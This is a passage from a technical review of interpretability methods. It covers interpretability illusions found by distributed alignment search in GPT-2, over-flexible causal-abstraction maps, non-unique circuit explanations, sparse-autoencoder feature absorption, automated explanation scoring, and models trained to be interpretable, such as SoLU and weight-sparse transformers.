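h_new = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

Coordinate b is now −1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the output changes. The difference in a determined how far to move, and moving along the diagonal also changed b. If v makes an angle θ with the a axis, b changes by −2 cos θ sin θ, or −sin 2θ, which is largest in magnitude at 45 degrees. Gradient descent that maximises the effect will therefore turn v towards the diagonal, which scores best even though it is the worst possible description of where the information is *used*.

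The false direction can produce exactly the right output. Makelov and colleagues describe a toy network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third value. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from x = 5. Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal of the first two values gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Both patches give the same output, so no score based on the output alone can distinguish the two explanations.

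They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small by searching for where the model stores which of the two names comes first. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) write this information to the residual stream, and the name movers in later layers read it. They searched once in the layer 8 MLP, to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role, and once in the residual stream just after it. This MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations affect nothing, which leaves many candidates for a.

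The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removes. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher logit. For the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of the direction is the part that has no effect on where the main name movers attend.

| What the patch replaces | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
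| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three figures roughly agree. In the MLP, patching a single direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but replacing the entire activation, which includes that direction, makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The MLP therefore doesn't pass on the name's position when GPT-2 runs normally, and did so here only because of the single-direction patch.

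Testing on new prompts did not expose the problem, even though Makelov and colleagues tested every direction on names, objects, places and sentence templates that the search had not used. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction. Its effect was stronger than the original direction's, even though that effect couldn't reflect anything the MLP had learned.

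The same mechanism makes a successful edit poor evidence of where a model stored a fact, which casts doubt on a common way of locating facts. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model, they found MLP directions that switch a recalled fact, for instance making the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Again, the effect vanished without the disconnected part. They also showed that a popular method for editing facts, which makes a small change to one MLP's weights, is nearly equivalent in many layers to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part from these interventions, the scores for inserting the new fact fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means certainty. This may explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

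### Whether to call it an illusion

The developers of DAS dispute this reading. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions exist but call them discoveries about distributed representations, not illusions. (Geiger is also a co-author of the later conference version of the paper under attack.)

They first apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the toy network's third value, which both sides regard as a genuine carrier. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part, because raising the second value by 1 and lowering the third by 2 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8, which retains only 20% of the effect, so the true direction fails the test.

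That figure comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the test reject the true direction more strongly, but it makes the direction pass. Their broader point still holds, because the test can't separate the true direction from the false diagonal in this toy network. The diagonal's remainder points the same way as the true direction's, so the diagonal also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect and looks better than the true direction.

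Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in the toy example. Rotating the hidden layer would make the diagonal the carrier and the third value part of the false pair. GPT-2 is harder to relabel this way because its normal route for the name's position bypasses the MLP, so a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with another component's. The −8% figure for the whole MLP also doesn't depend on the disputed test.

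Wu and colleagues' second objection concerns the score. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. They consider this a failure to find anything, since their own studies have reached about 85%. They also warn that the share of the logit difference a patch removes can mislead. A patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half of the logit difference but has no noticeable effect. The warning is fair, but it isn't much of an objection here because GPT-2 starts far from even odds. Removing nearly half of its logit difference cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 35 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this job, and three with an effect of this size would flip the answer.

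The choice of score still matters in a search over locations. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and scored it by changed answers, the residual stream reached 70% and the MLP 4%. A search would have chosen the right location by either measure, but the MLP looks negligible only when scored by changed answers, the stricter measure.

Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. The experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction can pass that test by encoding only "return the other answer", and it would probably fail on any other pair. The experiment's effects are large, but it has no held-out test. The other real example has a good held-out test and a moderate effect.

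The remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. One could say that the MLP contains two signals about the name's position that normally cancel, and that the patch stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues recognise that this is mathematically equivalent to their account, but find it implausible because almost every MLP between two communicating components would then contain such a pair. Someone who wants to change GPT-2's answer can still use the direction, but it is wrong as an account of how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

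### Maps that do the computing themselves

DAS is a tool from causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with intermediate variables, then looks for activations that play the same causal role as those variables. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm might use a single variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then output the other name.

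An alignment map links the algorithm to the network through an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, with a block of coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables. To test the map, researchers run the network on two sentences, apply the map to both sets of activations, copy one block from the second set into the first, invert the map and let the network finish. If the giver comes first in one sentence and second in the other, then according to the algorithm the answer should switch to the other name. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

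DAS normally permits only linear maps, in effect rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and a network could store a variable in a more complicated form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be anything. They proved that *any* algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with *any* network, under five assumptions:

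1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave at least one spare in every layer.
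5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that set a variable to a value it could take on some input, as researchers normally do in these tests.

The reason is that the map can compute the variable itself, even if the network never does. Because the activations identify the input, the map can in effect look up the sentence, compute the variable, and write it into the reserved block, while keeping a record of the sentence in the spare coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can combine this record with the new value, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce activations that lead the network to that answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

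The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and a map that amounts to a lookup table might be impossible to learn. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. One small network was trained to judge, given two pairs of vectors, whether the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps located the intermediate comparisons in the network's first two layers but did much worse in the third. A flexible map was close to perfect in all layers, and it reached over 80% accuracy even before the network was trained.

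Sutter and colleagues got starker results on the indirect-object task, using four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With random weights, all four scored 100% under a flexible map, though the two smallest can't do the task even when fully trained. The 410-million model began to learn the task only about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage. The untrained networks violate the theorem's fifth assumption because they don't solve the task, so these experiments go beyond what the theorem covers.

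Even a flexible map cannot always be trained to fit an algorithm. On the task with pairs of vectors, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that stores the first vector, and every kind of map stayed near 50%. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the flexible map exceeded 99% on those 1,000 examples, so it had enough capacity to fit the small set but not the large one.

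A similar check explains the perfect scores on indirect objects. The original test used new sentences but familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the flexible map on different names, it failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. The false alignment in the untrained model had apparently depended on memorising particular names. New names did not expose the false direction in GPT-2's MLP, because that direction relied on a part of the MLP's activation that tracks the position for every name and affects nothing.

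Restricting the map to linear functions is the obvious remedy, and some evidence supports it. During training, the linear map's accuracy followed the 410-million-parameter model's own performance much more closely than the flexible map's did. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, although examples exist in small networks. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and a linear test can't confirm that. The restriction also isn't enough to prevent false explanations. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task, and the false direction in GPT-2 came from a linear search.

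### Many explanations with a perfect score

Even a restricted search can find explanations that tie for the best score. The following network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its two neurons respond to the number of inputs that are 1, and its output is three times the first neuron's activation minus four times the second's.

| Inputs on | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
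|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

A natural explanation is that one neuron computes OR (at least one input is on), the other computes AND (both are on), and the output is "OR but not AND". But both ways of assigning these roles fit every row of the table, because either neuron computes OR if we call it active whenever it is above zero, and AND if we call it active only at its highest value.

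We can test the two assignments with an intervention. With one input on, we set the first neuron to 0, its value when no input is on. The output becomes 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which we read as 0. If the first neuron computes OR, the algorithm predicts 0. If it computes AND, its value was already "off", so the algorithm predicts that the output stays at 1. The second assignment is therefore false, and the score was too weak a test to rule it out.

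Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that intervention doesn't always decide between explanations that score equally well. They trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and check each one. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They first searched it for circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates to its neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

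They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network, as causal abstraction does. They tried only two of the 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. This test intervenes on the neurons, which was enough to resolve the two-neuron example but not this one.

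Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

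The circuit counts overstate the disagreement, because a circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra neuron count as two. But Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits when they varied the network's size, so those totals are incomplete. They found that the number of explanations fell as networks had to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. A language model has to do far more with its parameters, so the counts may not carry over. Still, Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should have to show why.

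### Dictionaries that improve by leaving things out

A sparse autoencoder's penalty on active features can stop a feature for words beginning with "e" from activating on "elephant", as in the earlier example. Researchers call this feature absorption, and a short calculation shows why better optimisation makes it worse.

Let f₁ be the direction for "begins with e" and f₂ the direction for whatever is particular to elephants, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "elephant" is f₁ + f₂. Now let the dictionary's second feature point along f₂ + δf₁, where δ runs from 0 to 1, and lower the first feature's activation on "elephant" to 1 − δ. The total is

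(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

whatever δ is, so the reconstruction is always perfect. The penalty, however, changes. If it is the sum of the activations and every dictionary direction must have length 1, the activations on "elephant" are as follows:

| δ | "Begins with e" | "Elephant" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The dictionary whose first feature does not activate on "elephant" has the lowest penalty. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves the general result for any pair of features in which one occurs only when a broader one does. As absorption increases, reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity loss falls steadily, provided that the narrower feature sometimes occurs. Someone who used the first feature to detect words beginning with "e" would miss every occurrence of "elephant", and neither term of the training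 objective would reveal the error.

Many researchers have compared autoencoders by how well they trade sparsity against reconstruction, because they lacked broader tests. *SAEBench* (2025) adds tests of practical uses of the features, such as finding a concept or separating it from others. It reports that gains on the usual proxy scores do not reliably improve practical performance. The Matryoshka autoencoder does slightly worse on the proxies but much better at separating concepts. It trains nested dictionaries of different sizes, which helps keep broad features broad.

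Choosing between designs by their benchmark scores is also a form of optimisation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) observes that this field progresses through many small changes, each justified by benchmark scores, and that later work builds on whichever variant scored best. If a score is noisy, researchers will overlook real improvements and adopt changes that only look better.

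### Scoring an explanation in words

A feature still needs a description that people can read. Writing one for each of thousands of features takes too long by hand, so researchers use language models for both the writing and the marking. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for single neurons:

1. Show a language model some texts, with the feature's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what activates it.
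2. Give only the explanation to a second model, the simulator, and ask it to predict the feature's activation on each token of other texts.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

An explanation can score very well while leaving out what is wrong with the feature. Suppose the absorbed feature, which activates on every word beginning with "e" except "elephant", is explained as "words beginning with e". If we test this explanation on ten words that begin with "e", including "elephant", and ten that don't, the simulator predicts ten activations, nine of which occur, and the correlation score is 0.90. If "elephant" makes up one in a hundred of the e-words, the score is 0.99. If it never appears in the sample, the score is 1.

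*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, scores the resulting features automatically, and finds that the scores don't separate them from the features of trained models. One likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. Each word enters as its own vector, and traces of it persist through the random layers, so a feature can respond to a particular word even though the network has learned nothing about language. "Activates on the word *elephant*" may be a correct explanation of such a feature, but its score is not evidence that the explanation describes something the model learned.

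The score also doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. It found that a neuron's activations could correlate strongly with a concept while the neuron had little or no effect on tasks involving that concept.

Suppose someone trains the explainer on this score, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many explanations and fine-tuning on the best. Based on how the score works, the explainer should get better at noticing common patterns, which is a real improvement, but mentioning rare exceptions would add little to its reward. Only an experiment could show how large these effects are. In the example, if one e-word in a hundred is "elephant", adding "except elephant" raises the reward by only 0.01, and the simulator's errors could easily outweigh that.

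The explainer can also exploit the simulator's biases, because it is rewarded for words that make this particular simulator predict well. A list of frequent trigger words might beat a correct statement of the concept if the simulator follows lists more reliably. If the simulator tends to predict activations that are too widespread, a falsely narrow explanation could compensate. Fresh texts would not expose either problem, since the simulator has the same biases on all of them. A different simulator, or a person making the predictions, would be a better check. Texts that include near misses would help check the exceptions.

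The risk is smaller when the explainer learns from outcomes that don't come from a simulator, for example when a language model learns to predict the effect of a patch.

### Choosing a remedy

When a score is weak, researchers need a different measurement. Patching the whole MLP provided one for the false direction in GPT-2, and changing one neuron provided one for the two readings of the XOR network. More data of the same kind may not help. Makelov and colleagues' new prompts did not lower the false direction's score because they tested whether its effect generalises, which it does, and not whether the MLP normally produces that effect.

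If the class of explanations is too rich, adding another test of the output may not be enough, because someone can retrain a flexible map to pass that test too. The class itself needs a limit or a penalty for complexity. Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to an older dispute about probes, where a powerful probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, or preferring the probe with the shortest description. None of these proposals settled how much complexity is too much, and Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Someone with good reason to expect a linear representation can restrict the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity without such a reason.

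If several explanations are equally good, neither remedy will select just one. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out either, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest first asking whether the purpose requires a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Likewise, an engineer who only needs to predict or control a network could accept any explanation that supports those uses.

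Some explanations tie because the network itself is redundant, as with heads A and B. A circuit with either head correctly describes one route to the answer, and is false only if someone presents it as the only route.

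## Training a model to be easier to interpret

In all the work described so far, researchers tried to explain a network without changing it. They can also build some measure of interpretability into a network's design or training, in the hope that the resulting model will leave less to explain. These structural measures score how the network is organised, such as how many connections it uses, whereas rewards from probes depend on what the network represents.

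Training can raise an interpretability score without making the model simpler. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to both French text and sport, and the score counts neurons whose strongest activations share one theme. Training could raise the score by moving the response to sport to a separate neuron, which would make the layer easier to read. It could also shrink the original neuron's response to sport to a hundredth of its size and have a later layer multiply that response by a hundred. The neuron's strongest activations would then all be on French text, so the score would rise, but the model would still use the neuron for both. Deleting the neuron's weak activations would make this second model worse at sport, but wouldn't harm the model with a separate sport neuron.

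Training can also make the *measure* more accurate on the model without simplifying the model, for instance by getting the model used to the interventions used in the test. The table gives the results to expect from three checks, though real cases can be mixtures.

| What training did | Delete what the measure ignores | Apply a different measure of simplicity | Try the measure where the answer is known |
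|---|---|---|---|
| Made the model simpler | little is lost | it improves too | about as accurate as before |
| Moved the complexity | much is lost | no gain, or a loss | less accurate |
| Made the measure more accurate | as much is lost as before | no change | more accurate |

### Neurons that prefer one class

Researchers who study image classifiers have often described a network through neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as dogs. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons by putting selectivity into the loss. They scored each neuron (strictly, each feature map of a convolutional network) by

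SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

where μ_max is its average activation on the class it responds to most, μ_rest is its average on the other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They averaged the index over the neurons in each layer and then over layers, leaving out the output layer, to get a single figure S. The network then trained on

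loss = cross-entropy − α × S

so a positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it.

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. Without a penalty, ResNet18 reached 51.6% test accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, with an average selectivity of 0.35. (A neuron with that score responds about twice as strongly to its top class as to the others.) With α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy below that level. ResNet20 and a version of VGG16, both tested on CIFAR10, gained no accuracy but lost little. ResNet20 lost about two percentage points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20.

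Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. For ResNet18 the drop was significant even at the smallest weight tested, and at α = 5 accuracy had fallen to about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the possibility that neurons were earning the reward by staying silent on nearly every image and responding faintly to a few, because most neurons were still active on at least 80% of inputs when accuracy had already dropped. The experiment didn't test whether people would find the more selective networks easier to understand.

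A network could reduce the penalty by moving selectivity from individual neurons into combinations of neurons. Suppose one neuron averages 1.0 on cats and 0.8 on dogs, and a second does the reverse. Each has a selectivity of only 0.11. But five times the first minus four times the second gives 1.8 for cats and 0 for dogs, which is perfectly selective, and an index computed neuron by neuron doesn't measure this. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the most selective linear combination. Its selectivity fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, so outside those layers the networks hadn't simply moved selectivity into combinations. In the last two, the best combination stayed about as selective under every penalty, so any selectivity that the individual neurons lost had probably moved into combinations.

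Even the earlier layers must still carry information about classes in some form, since the networks classify images about as well. A linear search can't show what that form is. Selectivity is therefore a poor target in either direction, because a network can lose most of it and still classify images well, while forcing more of it makes the network perform worse.

### Softmax linear units

Language models have a related problem, since many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to reduce this by changing the architecture instead of the loss. An MLP layer normally applies a fixed function to each neuron separately. They made the neurons compete:

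SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, giving larger numbers much larger shares. If a layer multiplies each input by its share, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) keep nearly all of their one strong value, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons shrinks.

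On its own, the SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. To restore performance, the team followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a standard operation that subtracts the average from a vector and rescales it to a fixed length. The resulting models performed as well as ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

To measure interpretability, members of the team looked at texts on which a neuron activated strongly and decided in a minute or two whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model a neuron came from. Among models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33%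 and 42%, a difference of about five neurons out of 60, which could be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model, so competition between neurons can't account for the whole gain.

The LayerNorm also undoes much of what the SoLU does. For example, in a layer of eight neurons, suppose one feature activates a single neuron at 4 and another activates four neurons at 1 each. After the SoLU, the two activation vectors have lengths of about 3.5 and 0.37, so the spread-out feature has almost disappeared. After the LayerNorm, they have the same length, and later layers can use both. The team interpreted the activations before the LayerNorm, where the spread-out feature is hard to see.

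They found evidence that the models use this route. One of them sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, far more were unrelated to those words after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which set each example came from, so the evidence is informal, but it fits the finding that accuracy fell when the architecture suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the LayerNorm could restore them. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as superposition sneaking through.

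The score has an even odder weakness, which is that two models that compute the same function could get different interpretability scores. Softmax divides every neuron's value by the same total, and the LayerNorm cancels any factor that all the neurons share. A model that used x × exp(x) and skipped the division would therefore give exactly the same outputs. But the total differs from token to token, so skipping the division can change which texts activate a neuron most strongly, and those are the texts the evaluators read.

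Elhage and colleagues still consider SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand neurons they had made no progress on before, especially in the first layer. In a caveat added after publication, they are more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron whose strongest activations share one theme would usually have one theme overall, but they came to doubt this, particularly once someone optimises for the measure. SoLU moved some features onto their own neurons but made others harder to find. One could estimate the balance by deleting weak activations after the LayerNorm and checking whether this hurts a SoLU model more than an ordinary one.

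### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) later restricted the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all weights fixed at zero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others or take part in many unrelated computations.

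The method enforces sparsity directly, without a penalty in the loss. After every training step, the program keeps the weights in each matrix that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix contains 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 and may keep half its weights, the last two become zero. They still receive gradients, so a later update can make them nonzero again. The limit starts at all the weights and falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

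The measure of interpretability is the size of the circuits that the model uses for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. These nodes are much smaller than the heads and MLP layers of the indirect-object circuit. For each task, Gao and colleagues learned a mask over the nodes, using the task loss instead of the KL divergence, and mean-ablated the nodes it excluded. Each node is either fully kept or fully ablated when the model runs, which avoids the problem of half-kept components. They then counted the edges in the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right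 answer a probability of about 86%, and took the geometric mean of the counts over the tasks.

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, at any given task loss, than those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and a later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits badly damaged performance on their tasks, so the models depended on them.

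Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run, partly because current chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. With the total number of weights held fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits but a worse model. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gives smaller circuits and a better model, but the team had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. More training text generally improved the model's predictions but made its circuits larger. The team doesn't expect sparse models ever to match the ability of frontier models, and sees them as objects of study.

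They have also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one, by training it alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about how a line of code should end, worked less well. The team calls these results preliminary.

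### Simpler wiring, or complexity elsewhere

Some of the simplification appears to be real, because one circuit led to a correct prediction about the intact model. In this circuit, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal, and a long nested list should make the model close only one bracket. The unpruned model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use a similar algorithm that is harder to find.

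The same circuit also has complexity that an edge count misses, because a single channel stores the nesting depth in the size of its activation, with different levels for no list, a list, and a list within a list. Gao and colleagues investigated this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values and measuring how far performance fell. The results were noisy, but among models of equal total size, those with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance. As the weights became sparser, then, the edge count improved while performance on the two-value test worsened. This would be expected if some complexity had moved from the wiring into the activations, but bigger circuits may simply tolerate rounding better.

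Another part of the complexity was deliberately moved into a dense table, which is exempt from the sparsity rule and adjusts the prediction based on the last token alone. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Because of it, the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs. Moving complexity does no harm if people can still read it, and they can read this table without reverse-engineering it because each entry is just the boost that one token gives to another.

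The circuit diagrams also cover only the chosen tasks. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and components the team left out of its description have another 1,217. The edges outside the circuits presumably matter on other text, and a count of task circuits doesn't include them.

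A more serious doubt concerns the search for circuits. The blog post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, while on the third the advantage was smaller and not every sparse model had it. Drori then ran the search on an absurd task, continuing "when leo went to the woods," with "is" and the same sentence about Rita with "when". It found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Because the search can switch off thousands of nodes, it can evidently build a behaviour from those that remain.

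Other circuits did real tasks in the wrong way. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", for Leo. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a male and a female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun for the sex opposite to the second person's. On sentences with two people of the same sex, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits from the 77 successful searches were almost always wrong. Some nodes also changed their meaning. For example, one distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

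LayerNorm again helped to hide the problem. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so the final LayerNorm amplifies it more than in the full model, and a few nodes with weak effects can then determine the answer. When Drori held the amplification at its original level, the circuits needed to reach a given loss were much larger. The change improved behaviour on same-sex pairs in one model but worsened it in another.

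These failures may be worse than those in OpenAI's circuits. Drori set the missing nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits. He later acknowledged that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the "he" or "she" task. Drori also stresses that the findings count against the pruning method, not against sparse training.

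However, they leave the sixteen-fold figure uncertain, because it comes from this kind of search. Drori's sparse models were 8 to 32 times as wide as the dense one, which gave the search many more nodes to choose from. Part of the advantage could come from that extra choice. Repeating the comparison with a stricter search, such as one that uses adversarial ablation as VPD does, would test this. If sparse models still have much smaller circuits, the simplification is in the model. Comparing the sizes of nonsense circuits in sparse and dense models would also help, since those sizes reflect only what the search can build.

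A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether single weights have an explanation, without searching for circuits. The abstract of a closely related paper, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, explains why the weights are tested on the full range of training text. A component can do different jobs on different inputs, so an explanation that fits one task may miss the others. A pipeline built on language models supplies the explanations. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed the test, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70m.

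This is better evidence that sparse training changes the model, because the measure differs from the one that pruning optimises. The relevant figure is the one for nonzero weights, since zeros are trivial to explain. In a model with one nonzero weight in 1,000, a count that included zeros would reach 99.9% even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. A sparse model with random weights would be a useful control, because automatic scores for autoencoder features have failed to separate trained networks from random ones.

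### Training so that the measure is valid

A model built to be interpretable can also have hidden complexity in the parts that the design leaves unconstrained. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of older language models that used attention on top of a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence. The attention weights show exactly how much each intermediate vector contributes. The recurrent network has already mixed information from different words in these vectors, so a high weight on the fifth vector doesn't necessarily mean that the fifth word mattered, even though people read the weights as the importance of each word.

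One alternative is to train the model so that researchers can properly check explanations of its predictions, without trying to make its internals simpler. The explanations here are importance measures, which rank the words of an input by how much they affect the prediction. The usual test is to erase the top-ranked words and see whether the prediction changes. Suppose a model gives the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb" a 90% probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks "superb" first. Replacing that word with a mask lowers the probability to 45%. This drop may not confirm the ranking. If the model was never trained on reviews with masked words, masking "plot" might lower the probability just as much. The drop would then reflect the unfamiliar input and be little evidence that "superb" matters, which is the same problem as with zero ablation.

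*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes this confusion by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on texts with some words masked. Texts with words erased are then no longer unfamiliar to the model, which the researchers confirmed with a statistical test for out-of-distribution inputs. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets.

This training doesn't reward the model for a high faithfulness score, so it creates no pressure to move complexity to where the metric misses it, as rewarding selective neurons or small circuits might. It also creates no pressure to make the model simpler. The training improves the test, but only for the fine-tuned model, which may reason differently from the one it replaces. Having learned to handle missing words, it may rely more on backup words, so that erasing "superb" matters less than it would have before. The test's results can still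 be correct for the new model, but they don't automatically apply to a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

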